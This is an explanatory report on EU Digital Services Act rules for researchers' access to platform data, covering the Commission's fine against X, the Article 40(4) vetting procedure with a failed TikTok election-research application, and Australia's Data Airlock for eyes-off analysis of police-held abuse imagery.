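The DSA made researcher access a legal duty, which has applied to X since 28 August 2023. Article 40(12) requires very large platforms and search engines to give researchers data that anyone can see in the service's interface. The Commission designates these services, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. National regulators run a separate procedure for non-public data under Article 40(4). Researchers who want public data apply directly to the platform, so the company under study makes the first decision.

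Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the research. They must be able to keep the data secure and protect personal information, and they must show that the data and time period they request are necessary and proportionate. They may use the data only for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections.

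Platforms must give access "without undue delay" and, where technically possible, in real time, but the law sets no deadline in days. In X's case, the European Commission looked for delays that served no purpose. X had notified nearly all its successful applicants on one of two dates, although they had applied at different times, and the Commission concluded that X was holding some applications back. The same rule covers the amount of data. X gave every approved researcher the Pro plan's million posts a month, whatever they had asked for, and disclosed this limit only after approving them. One researcher told X in March 2024 that a million was too few, answered several rounds of questions, and apparently still had no decision by late September. A delay that long can make the data useless for a study of an election.

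### The decision against X

The EU fined X €120 million in December 2025. Of this, €40 million was for restricting researchers' access to data, according to Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists the other two breaches as X's paid blue checkmarks, which misled users about whose accounts were genuine, and its poor public database of adverts.

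The finding on adverts also affects research on misuse. Users had to name an advertiser to search the database, so they couldn't look for campaigns they didn't already know about. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that every search took at least 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even if it found nothing, because X had built in the delay. A French research institute found only 58% of the adverts that a sample of users had seen in the database. The missing adverts probably came from accounts that X had suspended or their owners had deleted, and a researcher would expect many of the scams to come from those accounts.

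For the first ten weeks after the law took effect, X had no application form for researchers. X told the European Commission that researchers could have written to a general email address for questions about EU rules. It received no requests at that address, but received 151 in the two months after it launched a form on 9 November 2023. The Commission reasonably inferred that researchers had not known about the email route.

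X approved no applications until 26 January 2024. By 8 May it had approved 12 and rejected 243, an acceptance rate of 4.7%. Three employees reviewed the applications alongside other duties, and X gave the Commission no indication that they knew the research field. Most rejections consisted of a standard sentence and a note that X would not read replies.

Many of the applications may have been poor, so a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that X broke the law. The Commission did not challenge the rejections that X justified by a lack of detail. It concentrated on the 123 in which X said the research was not solely about systemic risks in the EU. It listed 12 of these as apparently unjustified and examined four in depth, using X's internal documents. In one case, X's staff had recorded no reasons before sending the rejection. In another, they had turned down a publicly funded project because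 it concerned misinformation but not, in their view, "any systemic risk in the EU".

X objected that four cases were too few and that the Commission had picked them because they looked especially bad. This is right statistically. Even if X had approved all 12 listed applications, its acceptance rate would have risen only to about 9%, and the decision doesn't show how many of the other rejections were mistaken. But the documents show how X interpreted the law, and X defended the same interpretation in its reply to the Commission. An error in that interpretation would affect every application of the same type.

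### A US researcher and several elections

Marsh and Seiling illustrate X's approach with an imaginary researcher in the United States who collects posts about elections in several countries, some of them in the EU, to look for influence operations.

X's reviewers would first reject the application because the researcher works outside the EU. They rejected at least two real applicants for this reason, one of whom had answered X's questions for four months before X said that only organisations in the EU could have access. X argued that the DSA protects people in the EU, so its access rights should belong to researchers there, and that sending personal data abroad creates risks. According to the European Commission, the law requires the research to concern risks in the EU but does not restrict where researchers live. X must still follow data protection law when it sends data abroad, as it already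 does for paying customers.

The subject of the research would be the next obstacle. X told the Commission that research on one kind of content had to establish a link to X's "structural and operational systems characteristics", such as its algorithms. People carry out influence operations by using a platform, so this test would exclude most research on who runs them and how. The Commission pointed out that the DSA's definition of systemic risk covers how people use a service as well as its design, and that the law lists coordinated manipulation as a factor.

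X could also object to the posts about elections outside the EU. It read "solely" to mean that every use of the data must directly and exclusively serve the study of risks in the EU. The Commission reads the word as ruling out other purposes, such as training a commercial AI model, but it allows researchers to collect posts from other countries if they help explain a risk in Europe. This matters for influence operations because the same people may target several countries, and a researcher who sees only the European posts could mistake one campaign for several small ones. Marsh and Seiling note that the decision does not settle how far the published results may go beyond the EU.

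X's interpretation also affected applicants it approved. One proposed a deliberately narrow study of misinformation around an election, expecting that X could not refuse it. X still asked three times for confirmation that the study would not cover misinformation more broadly.

If the American researcher had no university or other employer, X could not refuse on that ground either. X's form required the name of an organisation, and under its internal guidelines, staff had to reject applicants without a suitable one. X replied that the Commission had not shown that X ever applied this rule. The Commission said it would be absurd to wait until X had applied it.

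The European Commission also found that access must be free, because the law says platforms "shall give" access. X argued that researchers often pay for data and pointed to a grant they could use, but the Commission calculated that the grant would buy six weeks of the Pro plan. The Commission added that even if a fee were lawful, the fee could not exceed the cost of providing the data.

X's most general defence was that the rules were unclear and that it had to be careful, because someone working for a hostile government could pose as a researcher and use the data to manipulate an election. The danger is real, but X sold the same data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, which a government can easily afford. In its rejection emails, X invited researchers to consider the paid plans. The Commission found that X mentioned privacy or security in only a small share of its rejections.

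X did succeed on some points. The Commission had objected to the six-month limit on access, but after hearing X's explanation, it accepted that the limit was not in itself a breach. It also no longer based its finding of infringement on its complaints about intrusive funding questions and an application form that gave researchers no copy of their answers.

### Scraping

Researchers can also collect public posts without the platform's help by scraping, or using a program to copy what appears on a web page. They need scraping to study how a platform recommends posts, which they do by setting up test accounts and recording the posts shown to each one. X's API does not allow this. They also need scraping to check whether the API leaves out anything that users can see. X admitted that its API did not include all public data.

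X's terms of service banned scraping without written permission. The ban could stop a project even if X never enforced it, because ethics boards are unlikely to approve research that breaks a platform's terms. X had also sued civil society researchers who criticised it. X defended the ban by arguing that scrapers overload its servers, threaten users' privacy and deprive it of income from its API. It cited Clearview, which built a face recognition business on photographs scraped from social media. X also said that researchers could ask for permission and that none had done so.

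The European Commission ruled that the contractual ban breaks the law when X applies it to researchers who qualify under Article 40(12). The law already gives these researchers the right to use public data, so making them ask first adds an undue delay. X may keep the ban for everyone else. The server argument is much weaker when the exemption covers only this small group. Clearview would not have qualified for the exemption.

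The ruling is less useful in practice than it sounds, because X may still use technical checks to find and block scrapers who do not qualify, and its systems cannot distinguish a professor's program from a spammer's by traffic alone. Marsh and Seiling explain that a blocked researcher would have to contact X and prove eligibility. X would again decide, at least at first, whether the researcher qualifies, and it would do so after the study had stopped.

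### The charge of censorship

Opponents of the DSA made these details public. On 28 January 2026 the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives published the Commission's decision, which it said it had obtained under subpoena. It called the document the EU's "full secret censorship decision". A 160-page report and a hearing followed. The Committee accused the Commission of trying to force X to hand over "coveted" internal data.

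Marsh and Seiling reply that the data were public posts, which X already sold, and that the European Commission has to publish a version of its decisions anyway. Their reply is convincing on researchers' access. The Commission ordered X to let more people read and analyse what users had posted, and this part of the decision does not require X to delete or demote anything. Critics could argue that such research may later help regulators demand changes in how X treats certain posts, since the DSA also obliges platforms to reduce systemic risks. But that is an objection to the duty to reduce risks, and the same research could equally show that a supposed risk is small, as the study of Russian accounts in 2016 did.

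The complaint about secrecy has more merit. Fabbri points out that the Commission keeps the evidence in its DSA investigations confidential by default, although researchers could in principle have reproduced most of its findings against X.

### What X has promised

On 15 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply, as Reuters' *EU accepts action plan by Elon Musk's X to become more transparent* reported. X promised to screen applications better and faster, provide data for free, and change its terms so they no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months to make the changes, until about mid-January 2027. An external auditor will then assess them.

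The national regulators' joint board had said in its June opinion that the plan was insufficient, mainly because the arrangements for the audit were weak. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, also point out that X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining "appropriate", and did not rule out blocking scrapers by technical means. They worry that the auditor will check only whether X has a form and a procedure. They think a better test would be to compare what the API delivers with what users see. X has previously changed auditors after a critical report on its handling of systemic risks.

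A company can challenge a DSA fine before the EU's General Court, but the challenge does not by itself suspend the duty to comply. Researchers have won one legal dispute over access to X's data, but Peers (2026) writes in *Digital Services Act* that the case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can sue the largest platforms for breaking the DSA or must leave enforcement to the Commission.

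### Meta, TikTok and other platforms

The European Commission opened proceedings over researchers' access to public data against TikTok in February 2024, AliExpress in March, Facebook and Instagram in April, and Temu in October. AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, settled its case in June 2025 by making binding commitments that cover this access. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had also broken the law, because their procedures were burdensome and often left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. Before the Commission makes a final decision, a company can respond to the preliminary finding, or offer commitments and avoid a fine.

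TikTok approves a larger share of researchers' applications for data access than X does. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a March 2026 talk by two researchers who follow these applications. TikTok had approved about three quarters of the applications it received, and X had rejected about three quarters. X's rejection rate was 95% in May 2024, so it may have improved, but the figures may not be comparable. The researchers' project runs a tracker to which applicants report their results voluntarily, and people with a grievance may be more likely to report. X made this objection to a report based on the tracker, which Jaursch, Ohme and Klinger also used for an early study of Article 40(12).

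Access is of limited use if the data are incomplete. Bekavac and Palmieri quantify the gaps that the audit found in Meta's and TikTok's research tools. Meta's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts shown to the auditors' test accounts. On TikTok, 18% to 23% of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules, and the rate was roughly twice as high for political posts. Some of the unavailable posts had reached millions of views. TikTok's tool also provided only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends to a user's browser, and it left out labels showing how the platform had moderated a post.

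To measure how well a platform detects influence operations, a researcher needs data on both the accounts it removed and those it missed. Twitter's archive contained only removed accounts. A research API contains accounts that are still active, but loses an operation's posts when the platform takes them down. Article 40(12) does not oblige platforms to keep removed posts available, because they are no longer public, so a researcher has to collect them before the platform removes them.

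The DSA doesn't define "publicly accessible", so platforms have set their own definitions. Meta has changed its definition three times since it launched its research tool. Bekavac and Palmieri argue that the term should cover everything a platform recommends to its users, along with all the information it sends to their devices. The definition will soon affect more services because, according to Peers, the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of the largest platforms and search engines in August 2026. Article 40(12) could give researchers a lot of data from Reddit, where most discussions are open to anyone, but it offers much less for ChatGPT, where misuse takes place in private conversations.

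## Non-public platform data: the EU's vetting of researchers

Article 40(12) of the DSA covers only data that users can already see. It excludes non-public data, such as a platform's records of the scam adverts it removed, the posts its users reported and the people who saw them. Researchers used to depend on the company's goodwill to get these records. Under Article 40(4), a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, can require a very large platform or search engine to give such data to researchers the regulator has vetted. Each approval covers a single project.

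Researchers could not use this right until the European Commission had written the detailed rules in a delegated act. That act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, dates from 1 July 2025 and took effect on 29 October. Under these rules, the company under study does not choose the researchers, set the final conditions or decide when access ends. Facebook and Twitter had kept at least some of these powers in their own programmes.

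### What researchers can request

The delegated act doesn't set a closed list of the data researchers can request. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator, which handles most large platforms, accepts requests for any type of data if the application meets the law's conditions, according to its FAQ, *Article 40 DSA* (2025). The act's preamble gives examples of data, and the table matches some of them to questions about misuse they could help answer.

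| Data named in the preamble | Possible use in research on misuse |
|---|---|
| Archives of moderated content and accounts | Estimating how many removals were mistaken, or tracing a network of fake accounts after its removal |
| Each user's exposure to content and engagement with it | Counting the people who saw a scam advert before the platform removed it |
| Advert targeting, profiling and prices | Finding out which groups fraudsters paid to reach, and at what cost |
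| Networks of relationships between users | Measuring how fake accounts reached real people |
| Changelogs of moderation systems, and tests of new features | Checking whether a change to the platform let more misuse through |
| Prices, quantities and characteristics of goods | Following sales of illegal products on marketplaces |

The moderation archives would let researchers study the removed posts that are missing from the public research tools. A vetted researcher could also request random samples of removed posts and of posts that the platform's classifier had scored but not flagged, and use them to estimate how often the classifier flags acceptable posts and how often it misses violating ones.

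Each platform must publish a data catalogue to help researchers decide what to request. The catalogue describes the data the platform holds, their structure and the platform's suggested conditions of access. It should include data on the risks that the platform identified in its annual risk assessment. The catalogue need not be complete, but researchers may request data it omits, so a platform cannot block a request by leaving the data out.

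Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial in a talk summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Applicants therefore have to guess what a platform records and then show that they need exactly those records. They could make a narrow request much more easily if they had seen the columns of the table they were asking for.

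### From application to decision

Applicants register on a portal run by the European Commission and file a separate application for each platform. A team that wants to follow one group of fake accounts across Facebook, TikTok and X needs three approvals, though it can reuse much of the application text. It may apply to the coordinator in its own country or directly to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The home coordinator only gives an opinion. For most large platforms, Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán makes the decision. It encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their home coordinator because it expects many applications.

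*Article 40 Data access and scrutiny* sets seven legal conditions for access to non-public data. Five largely match those for public data: independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding, data security, a necessary and proportionate request, and a focus on systemic risks in the EU. For non-public data, Article 40(4) extends that focus to the measures platforms take against those risks. Researchers must also belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

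Coimisiún na Meán requires applicants to show that they have no commercial interests, so disclosing one does not satisfy the independence condition. The coordinator checks the source, amount and duration of each funding contribution, including grants the team has applied for but not yet won. Applicants who request personal data must also name the legal basis for using them and show that they have assessed the risks to the people concerned.

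If the same data are available elsewhere, applicants have to justify requesting them through this procedure. Poor data quality in the other source is an acceptable reason under the delegated act, so the missing posts that auditors found in Meta's and TikTok's research tools could support an application. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers on its guidance page, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, to check first whether public data would meet their needs.

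The deciding coordinator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, from submission to decide on an application. It can take longer if it gives reasons, for example that the data would leave the EU or that sharing them might threaten the EU's security. It may consult data protection authorities and experts who have no ties to the researchers or the platform.

If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which obliges the platform to provide the data. The request specifies which data the researchers will receive, in what form, and when access begins and ends. The coordinator publishes an overview of the request on the portal. It does not publish rejected applications, so later applicants can learn from the mistakes in them only if the rejected applicants describe them.

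### How a platform can object

A platform has 15 days to ask the coordinator to amend the request. It may argue only that it does not have access to the data, or that providing them would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. In both cases it must propose another way of giving access, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

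A platform might object, for instance, that a record of how it detects fake accounts would help the people who run them avoid detection. The coordinator would consider how likely and how serious that harm is, and whether the conditions of access already prevent it. It could move the data into a secure enclave instead of withdrawing the request. Under the delegated act, commercial secrecy is likewise a reason to change how researchers get the data, but not an automatic reason to refuse access.

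A platform's claim that it does not have the data can be harder to test. The data may never have existed, or encryption may prevent the platform from reading them, as with some private messages. The platform must support the claim with evidence and say whether the problem is permanent. But Article 40 does not require platforms to keep records in case a researcher wants them, and an influence operation's posts may be gone before the coordinator sends its request.

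A platform that disagrees with the coordinator's decision can ask for mediation and must pay for it. The coordinator can decline to take part, and either side can end the mediation early. If they reach no agreement, the coordinator's decision stands.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Request for amendment | Platform | 15 days |
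| Decision on the amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Request for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Choosing a mediator and starting | Both | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Both | At most 40 working days |

If each step took the full time allowed, the procedure would last about 33 weeks, not counting extensions, the time the platform needs to prepare the data, or court cases. A team that applied the day after an election could wait more than seven months.

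Court cases over data requests are likely. Coimisiún na Meán notes that the EU rules do not expressly give platforms a right to appeal against a reasoned request or to refuse one, but national law may. According to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note by the Irish law firm Matheson, a platform that believes a researcher is not entitled to any data may need to appeal under Ireland's Broadcasting Act, and would have little time to do so. Matheson expects case law to develop quickly. Litigation may therefore delay access for the first approved researchers.

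### What researchers receive and what they may share

The coordinator chooses the form of access according to how sensitive the data are. It can require the platform to send the data to the researchers, who store them securely, or to make them available in a secure enclave run by the platform or an outside operator. The enclave's operator must give each researcher a separate login, record who uses the data, limit unauthorised copying and provide enough computing power for the project.

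The delegated act does not list output checking among these requirements, though a coordinator could add it. If the platform runs the enclave, it also keeps the logs of what the researchers studying it do there. A coordinator that wants researchers to work without the company monitoring them has good reason to choose an outside operator.

The platform must supply the documents that researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs. It cannot restrict standard analysis software or require researchers to delete data unless the reasoned request allows it. Changelogs would have helped the researchers who noticed that Facebook's URLs dataset had grown but could not tell what had changed. But the delegated act does not require anyone to check that the data are complete. The platform only has to notify the coordinator within three working days that it has given access. A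 mistake like the one that left half of Facebook's US users out of the URLs dataset could therefore go unnoticed for years again.

Vetted researchers may publish their results but may not show the data to peer reviewers or to colleagues outside the application. They must apply again to use the data in another project, add a team member or keep access beyond the end date. Another team that doubts a finding would have to apply for the same data itself, months or years later, when the platform may no longer have the data. The coordinator can end access early if it finds that a researcher no longer meets the conditions, but it must first let the researcher respond.

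### TikTok and the Romanian election

The best-documented application failed. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe how they and a colleague, a team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, tried to study the 2024 Romanian presidential election. They suspected that paid political content on TikTok had given some candidates an unfair advantage, partly through undisclosed advertising by influencers and partly through live streams that earned money. The European Commission had opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of election risks in December 2024, which supported the team's view that this was a systemic risk.

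The team wanted to measure how common such content was, whether the people who posted it disclosed that they were paid, and how TikTok and its users applied the platform's rules. They asked for public data that was hard to obtain because of faults in TikTok's research tool, such as all posts with certain hashtags or from certain accounts. They also asked for non-public data, including posts that users had reported, records of videos reshared outside TikTok, and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. With the reported posts and the guidelines, the researchers could have compared what users complained about with what TikTok's staff were supposed to do about it.

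They filed the application with the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, Coimisiún na Meán made the decision. It refused the application on 19 February 2026, after roughly the 80 working days the rules allow.

The application failed on five of the seven conditions. The most surprising failure was on affiliation, since the applicants worked full time at universities. They had submitted documents that were in neither English nor Irish, the only languages in which the deciding authority, Coimisiún na Meán, assesses documents. The regulator also found that they had not said enough about their independence from commercial interests, proved that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements, or justified the data and time periods they requested. Finally, they had not explained clearly enough which results they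 would publish and how they would protect personal data in doing so.

The application did not fail the other two conditions, the disclosure of funding and the purpose of the research. Coimisiún na Meán apparently accepted that paid political content in an election could be a systemic risk, a point on which X had rejected many applications for public data. The regulator's objections were mostly about evidence, which the team could supply in a new application, although by then the election would be even further in the past.

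Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had written the application like a grant proposal, with the kind of security and data management plans that had won them research funding. They now think that Article 40(4) is an administrative procedure whose outcome a platform can challenge in court, so each statement needs evidence that would hold up there. They had also assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply to an application filed in the Netherlands, but the Dutch opinion was not binding and the procedure came under Irish law.

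Another lesson they drew was that a researcher cannot apply alone. They describe the procedure as "an institutional application with a researcher's face". A university needs to involve its data protection officer, security staff, data managers and lawyers from the start. When several universities take part, they have to agree on common security standards, sign contracts with each other and decide who is liable if data leak. Few researchers know whom to ask, and the specialists would also have to learn about Article 40 and Irish law.

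They also concluded that they had applied too early. They applied on the first day, before the regulators had written guidance. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported Coimisiún na Meán's guidance for applicants on 20 February, one day after the refusal. But the team was better prepared than most, because two of its members had taken part in a European Research Council pilot that discussed how Article 40 would work in practice. Since they still failed on five conditions, the rules were probably too unclear for most other researchers.

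### Forty-nine applications and no approvals

National coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, and common subjects included the spread of illegal content, transparency in advertising and AI features. A Commission official quoted in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) said regulators were getting closer to granting access after a difficult start.

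Four months later, in her talk on 16 September, Weller said that coordinators had still approved no applications under Article 40(4), according to Bruns. By then the normal limit of 80 working days had passed for all 49, even any that arrived on 19 May. The coordinators must therefore have refused each application, extended its deadline or missed the deadline, unless the applicant had withdrawn. Refusals are not published, so outsiders cannot tell how many applications had each outcome.

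Regulators approved no applications in the first ten and a half months of the new procedure, while even X approved 12 applications for public data in just over eight months. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because public posts are much less sensitive than user reports or viewing histories, and a regulator's mistake with the first approval could damage the whole scheme.

The 49 applications probably understate the demand for data. Before the procedure opened, 116 researchers answered Coimisiún na Meán's survey about their needs and the barriers they expected, and the work of applying may have deterred some of them.

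### How strict the vetting should be

The regulator has strong reasons to be careful. It makes companies hand over information about people who never agreed to take part in a study, and a leak could reveal which political videos someone watched or whom they reported. The law requires it to consider users' interests as well as the platform's security and trade secrets. It also has to oversee researchers after granting access, which Matheson considers unusual for a regulator of this kind. Platforms may also go to court, so an approval based on weak evidence could lead to a ruling that makes later applications harder.

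Goanta and Iamnitchi agree with much of this, even though they lost. They regard research on weaknesses in European elections as some of the most sensitive possible with social media data, and as citizens they would be disappointed if access came without strict safeguards. They also warn that incomplete applications waste places in a long queue, most of which one national authority with limited resources must handle.

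Other researchers complain about the amount of work. Weller's list of requirements includes a data management plan, a data protection impact assessment (a formal study of the risks to the people in the data) and compliance with ISO 27001 and 27002, two international standards for information security. The delegated act does not mention these standards, but applicants have to prove somehow that their systems are safe. According to Weller, coordinators ask researchers several rounds of questions before considering approval. This is slow, but better for applicants than a refusal over a problem they could have fixed.

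Some of the burden on researchers does nothing to protect users. Users are safer if a university has secure computers, but they gain nothing when a regulator counts an employment document against a professor because it is in the wrong language. Separate applications for each platform and each new team member also add work without making the data much safer. The security requirement would be cheaper to meet if coordinators approved a few secure enclaves that many universities could share. Goanta and Iamnitchi likewise call for more standardisation, because each institution has to work out the requirements for itself.

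Strict confidentiality can also make it harder for other scientists to trust the results. Reviewers who cannot see the data cannot check the analysis, and a journal may hesitate to publish a study that nobody can reproduce. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that very sensitive work may need new forms of peer review and publication. The coordinator could admit a reviewer to the enclave under the same conditions as the researchers, but the present rules would require the reviewer to be part of the original application.

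### Data protection law

The delegated act settles the kind of data protection dispute that held up Facebook's URLs dataset. Because a reasoned request obliges a platform to provide data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, allows the platform to process any personal data necessary to comply without its users' consent.

Researchers need their own legal basis for processing personal data, which can be a task in the public interest or a legitimate interest that outweighs the risks to the people concerned. Sensitive information, such as political opinions or health, requires a further justification based on substantial public interest or scientific research. A study of who watched which candidate's videos would need this further justification, because viewing habits can reveal a person's politics. The coordinator may consult the data protection authorities,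 which keep the power to decide whether the researchers comply with data protection law.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings these authorities together, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* on 17 September 2026. The guidelines affect what data will exist for researchers to request. If a user switches to a feed that does not depend on profiling, the platform should stop collecting data to profile that user. Researchers who compare the two kinds of feed will therefore have less information about users who chose the one without profiling.

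The guidelines also discourage platforms from permanently storing a user's age or age range solely because of the DSA's duty to protect minors. This is good for privacy but makes it harder to study how often scams or sexual approaches reach children, since the platform may have no reliable record of who is a child. The EDPB considers that a platform which has identified systemic risks will probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. Such an assessment would be useful to researchers, but whether it counts as "data" is disputed.

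### What counts as data

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms exploit this by taking the word to mean numerical datasets that they have predefined, aggregated and anonymised. Such datasets suit some statistical research but are of little use to scholars who read individual posts closely or study how organisations make decisions.

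The narrow meaning would exclude much of the best evidence for research on misuse. Researchers need the adverts themselves and the instructions given to moderators to learn what a scam advert looked like, which rule a moderator applied to it, and how the fraudster changed it after the first rejection. A table of monthly removals would not show any of this. Goanta and Iamnitchi asked for both reported posts and internal guidelines.

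The broad meaning has better support in the rules. The preamble to the delegated act mentions archives of moderated content and individual users' exposure to content, which nobody could study from totals alone. *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* also includes internal documents and personalised recommendation histories among the non-public data that researchers can request. But the preamble doesn't mention every kind of internal document, and a platform could still argue that its moderators' handbook is a trade secret. The platform would then have to use the amendment procedure to show that disclosing the handbook creates a significant vulnerability. A coordinator will have to approve a request for such material before that argument can be tested.

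### Limits in the law

Article 40(4) applies only to services that the Commission has designated. These include social networks, search engines and, as Peers notes, marketplaces such as Temu and Shein and several pornography sites. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), the duty to give access covers its search function. Article 40(4) does not cover smaller platforms, banks or police forces. For the motorbike that never arrived, a vetted researcher could request the advert, the seller's account and the platform's record of complaints, but would still have to ask the banks for the payment records.

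*Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that, as with public data, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU but the researchers may work anywhere. A scam that ruins a few hundred people may not count as a systemic risk, so an applicant would have to connect it to a wider problem, such as a platform's failure to screen its advertisers.

To receive non-public data, a researcher must belong to an organisation that meets the EU's legal definition of a research organisation. This rule is stricter than the one for public data, which researchers without a university affiliation can also request. Charities may qualify if they carry out scientific research to support a public-interest mission. Independent researchers and reporters at commercial newspapers do not qualify unless they join a qualifying organisation, even though journalists have exposed many influence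 operations and scams.

Article 40 also does not exempt researchers from criminal law. A team studying child sexual abuse on a large platform could ask how often hashes matched, how long the material stayed online and what happened to the accounts that uploaded it. But a reasoned request alone would not let the team lawfully receive the images, and without them it cannot train or test a classifier that recognises new ones.

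## Police-held abuse imagery: Australia's Data Airlock

Police, unlike researchers, can hold abuse images, which they collect and label as part of their work. According to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, child abuse investigations routinely produce labelled collections of more than 100,000 images or videos. Hardly any outside researchers have been able to use such collections. *Sustaining Future Digital Forensics Through Intelligent Automation* (Dalins, 2019), a doctoral thesis by an Australian Federal Police (AFP) officer, found no record of police opening a dataset to research, apart from arrangements for single cases. One team had indirect access to a single hard drive from a Brazilian investigation. A classifier trained on one drive may learn one offender's preferences instead of what abuse images have in common.

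An ordinary secure enclave is not enough for abuse images, because it stops researchers from copying the material but still lets them view it, which is itself harmful and usually illegal. Australian law prohibits accessing and transmitting the material as well as possessing it, so moving the images into a university's enclave could be an offence even if nobody copied them out.

Eyes-off analysis avoids this by running the researcher's code where the data is held and giving the researcher only the results. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of OpenSAFELY, which lets academics analyse patients' medical records in place without seeing the raw data. Australia's Data Airlock applies the same idea to abuse images. The AFP built it with Data61, CSIRO's data science arm. Monash University in Melbourne hosts it.

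Monash University's *Over-exposed* (2019) announced the airlock in July, along with a new laboratory that the university runs with the AFP. The university promised that researchers around the world would be able to use the airlock. Dalins, who co-directs the laboratory, had described a narrower group, "trusted research and industry partners", according to CIO's *AFP and Monash apply AI to protect investigators from child exploitation material*.

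### One project from start to finish

If a university researcher wants to train a classifier to recognise abuse images that nobody has catalogued, the AFP first has to turn seized files, which investigators have already labelled for criminal cases, into a usable dataset and agree on its format and labels with the researcher. Police staff then load the images into encrypted storage, which Rolan and colleagues call the restricted zone. They have to do this at the data centre because nobody can load data into the zone remotely.

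The researcher meanwhile writes the program and tests it on harmless photographs. The airlock uses standard software environments published by the chipmaker Nvidia, so the researcher can reproduce them on another computer. The program must be written in Python or have a Python wrapper, and it must use common libraries. Because of these limits, the police only have to check the researcher's own code, not a whole software environment.

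The researcher uploads the code through a website in the public zone, the only part of the airlock connected to the internet. A vetter, who is a data scientist at the AFP, checks the code for anything that could carry images out, whether by design or by accident. To approve the code, the vetter computes its hash and signs the hash with a private cryptographic key. If anyone later changes even one character of the code, the signature will no longer match. The vetter signs on a separate computer and the airlock never stores the key, so an intruder in the airlock could not forge an approval.

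The approved code then waits in a queue for the secure zone, a high-performance computer that can train large models. This computer checks the signature, creates a temporary isolated environment (the "airlock") and obtains a one-time credential for the images. The code trains the classifier on one part of the dataset and tests it on another. The researcher can see the code's place in the queue, but cannot watch or correct it as it runs.

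When the program finishes, the computer disconnects the images and deletes the temporary workspace. It sends the model, results and logs to the vetter, who checks them for traces of the restricted data and releases what is acceptable, such as accuracy figures and performance graphs. If the program crashed or the classifier did badly, the researcher has to revise the code and submit it for approval again.

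| Who | Role | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| AFP investigators | Seize the images and label them | The images |
| AFP data specialists | Prepare the dataset and load it on site | The images, as far as preparation requires |
| AFP vetters | Approve code and check outputs | The code, models, results and logs |
| Outside researchers | Write the code and interpret the results | Their own code, the job's status and approved outputs |
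| Monash University | Hosts the system | No images, though it houses the equipment |

As in Meta's enclave, the organisation that holds the data makes every decision. The police choose whom to work with, which code runs and which results leave. This matters little for research on tools that recognise abuse images, because the police want those tools themselves. But a researcher who wanted to measure how often officers label images wrongly would need the same police force's permission to do the study and to release the findings.

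The first version also had technical weaknesses. It could run only one job at a time, and vetters checked all code and results by hand. While a job was running, the whole secure-zone computer could access the images, not just the isolated environment. Rolan and colleagues thought it possible, though unlikely, that an intruder on that computer could fake a request for the images. They suggested that vetters sign each data request as well as the code.

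### Why other protections were not enough

Rolan and colleagues, who built the airlock, considered simpler ways to protect the images, such as security clearances, confidentiality agreements or temporary jobs inside the police for researchers. These measures usually involve a check at the start of a project, but the project may later grow, a partner's motives may change, or criminals may break into a researcher's computer. An agreement between a university and a police force cannot override criminal law. A government can sometimes grant an exemption, but the researcher would still have to look at the images.

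Anonymising the images would not make them lawful to share. Blurring the faces would also remove information that a classifier may need, since a face is often the best evidence of a person's age.

Cryptography looks more promising because it can keep data unreadable while a computer works on them. With homomorphic encryption, a program calculates with encrypted data and produces an encrypted answer, which someone with the key can decrypt to get the correct result. But it supports only a limited set of operations and is extremely slow. Most of the research has applied trained models, often simplified ones, to encrypted data, and training a large image classifier is much more demanding.

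Another option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that other programs on the same computer cannot read. It can make this kind of work at least ten times slower, and attackers have found ways to break into the hardware. It also does not stop the researcher's own code from copying an image into its results, so the airlock depends on human vetters to inspect the code and the results.

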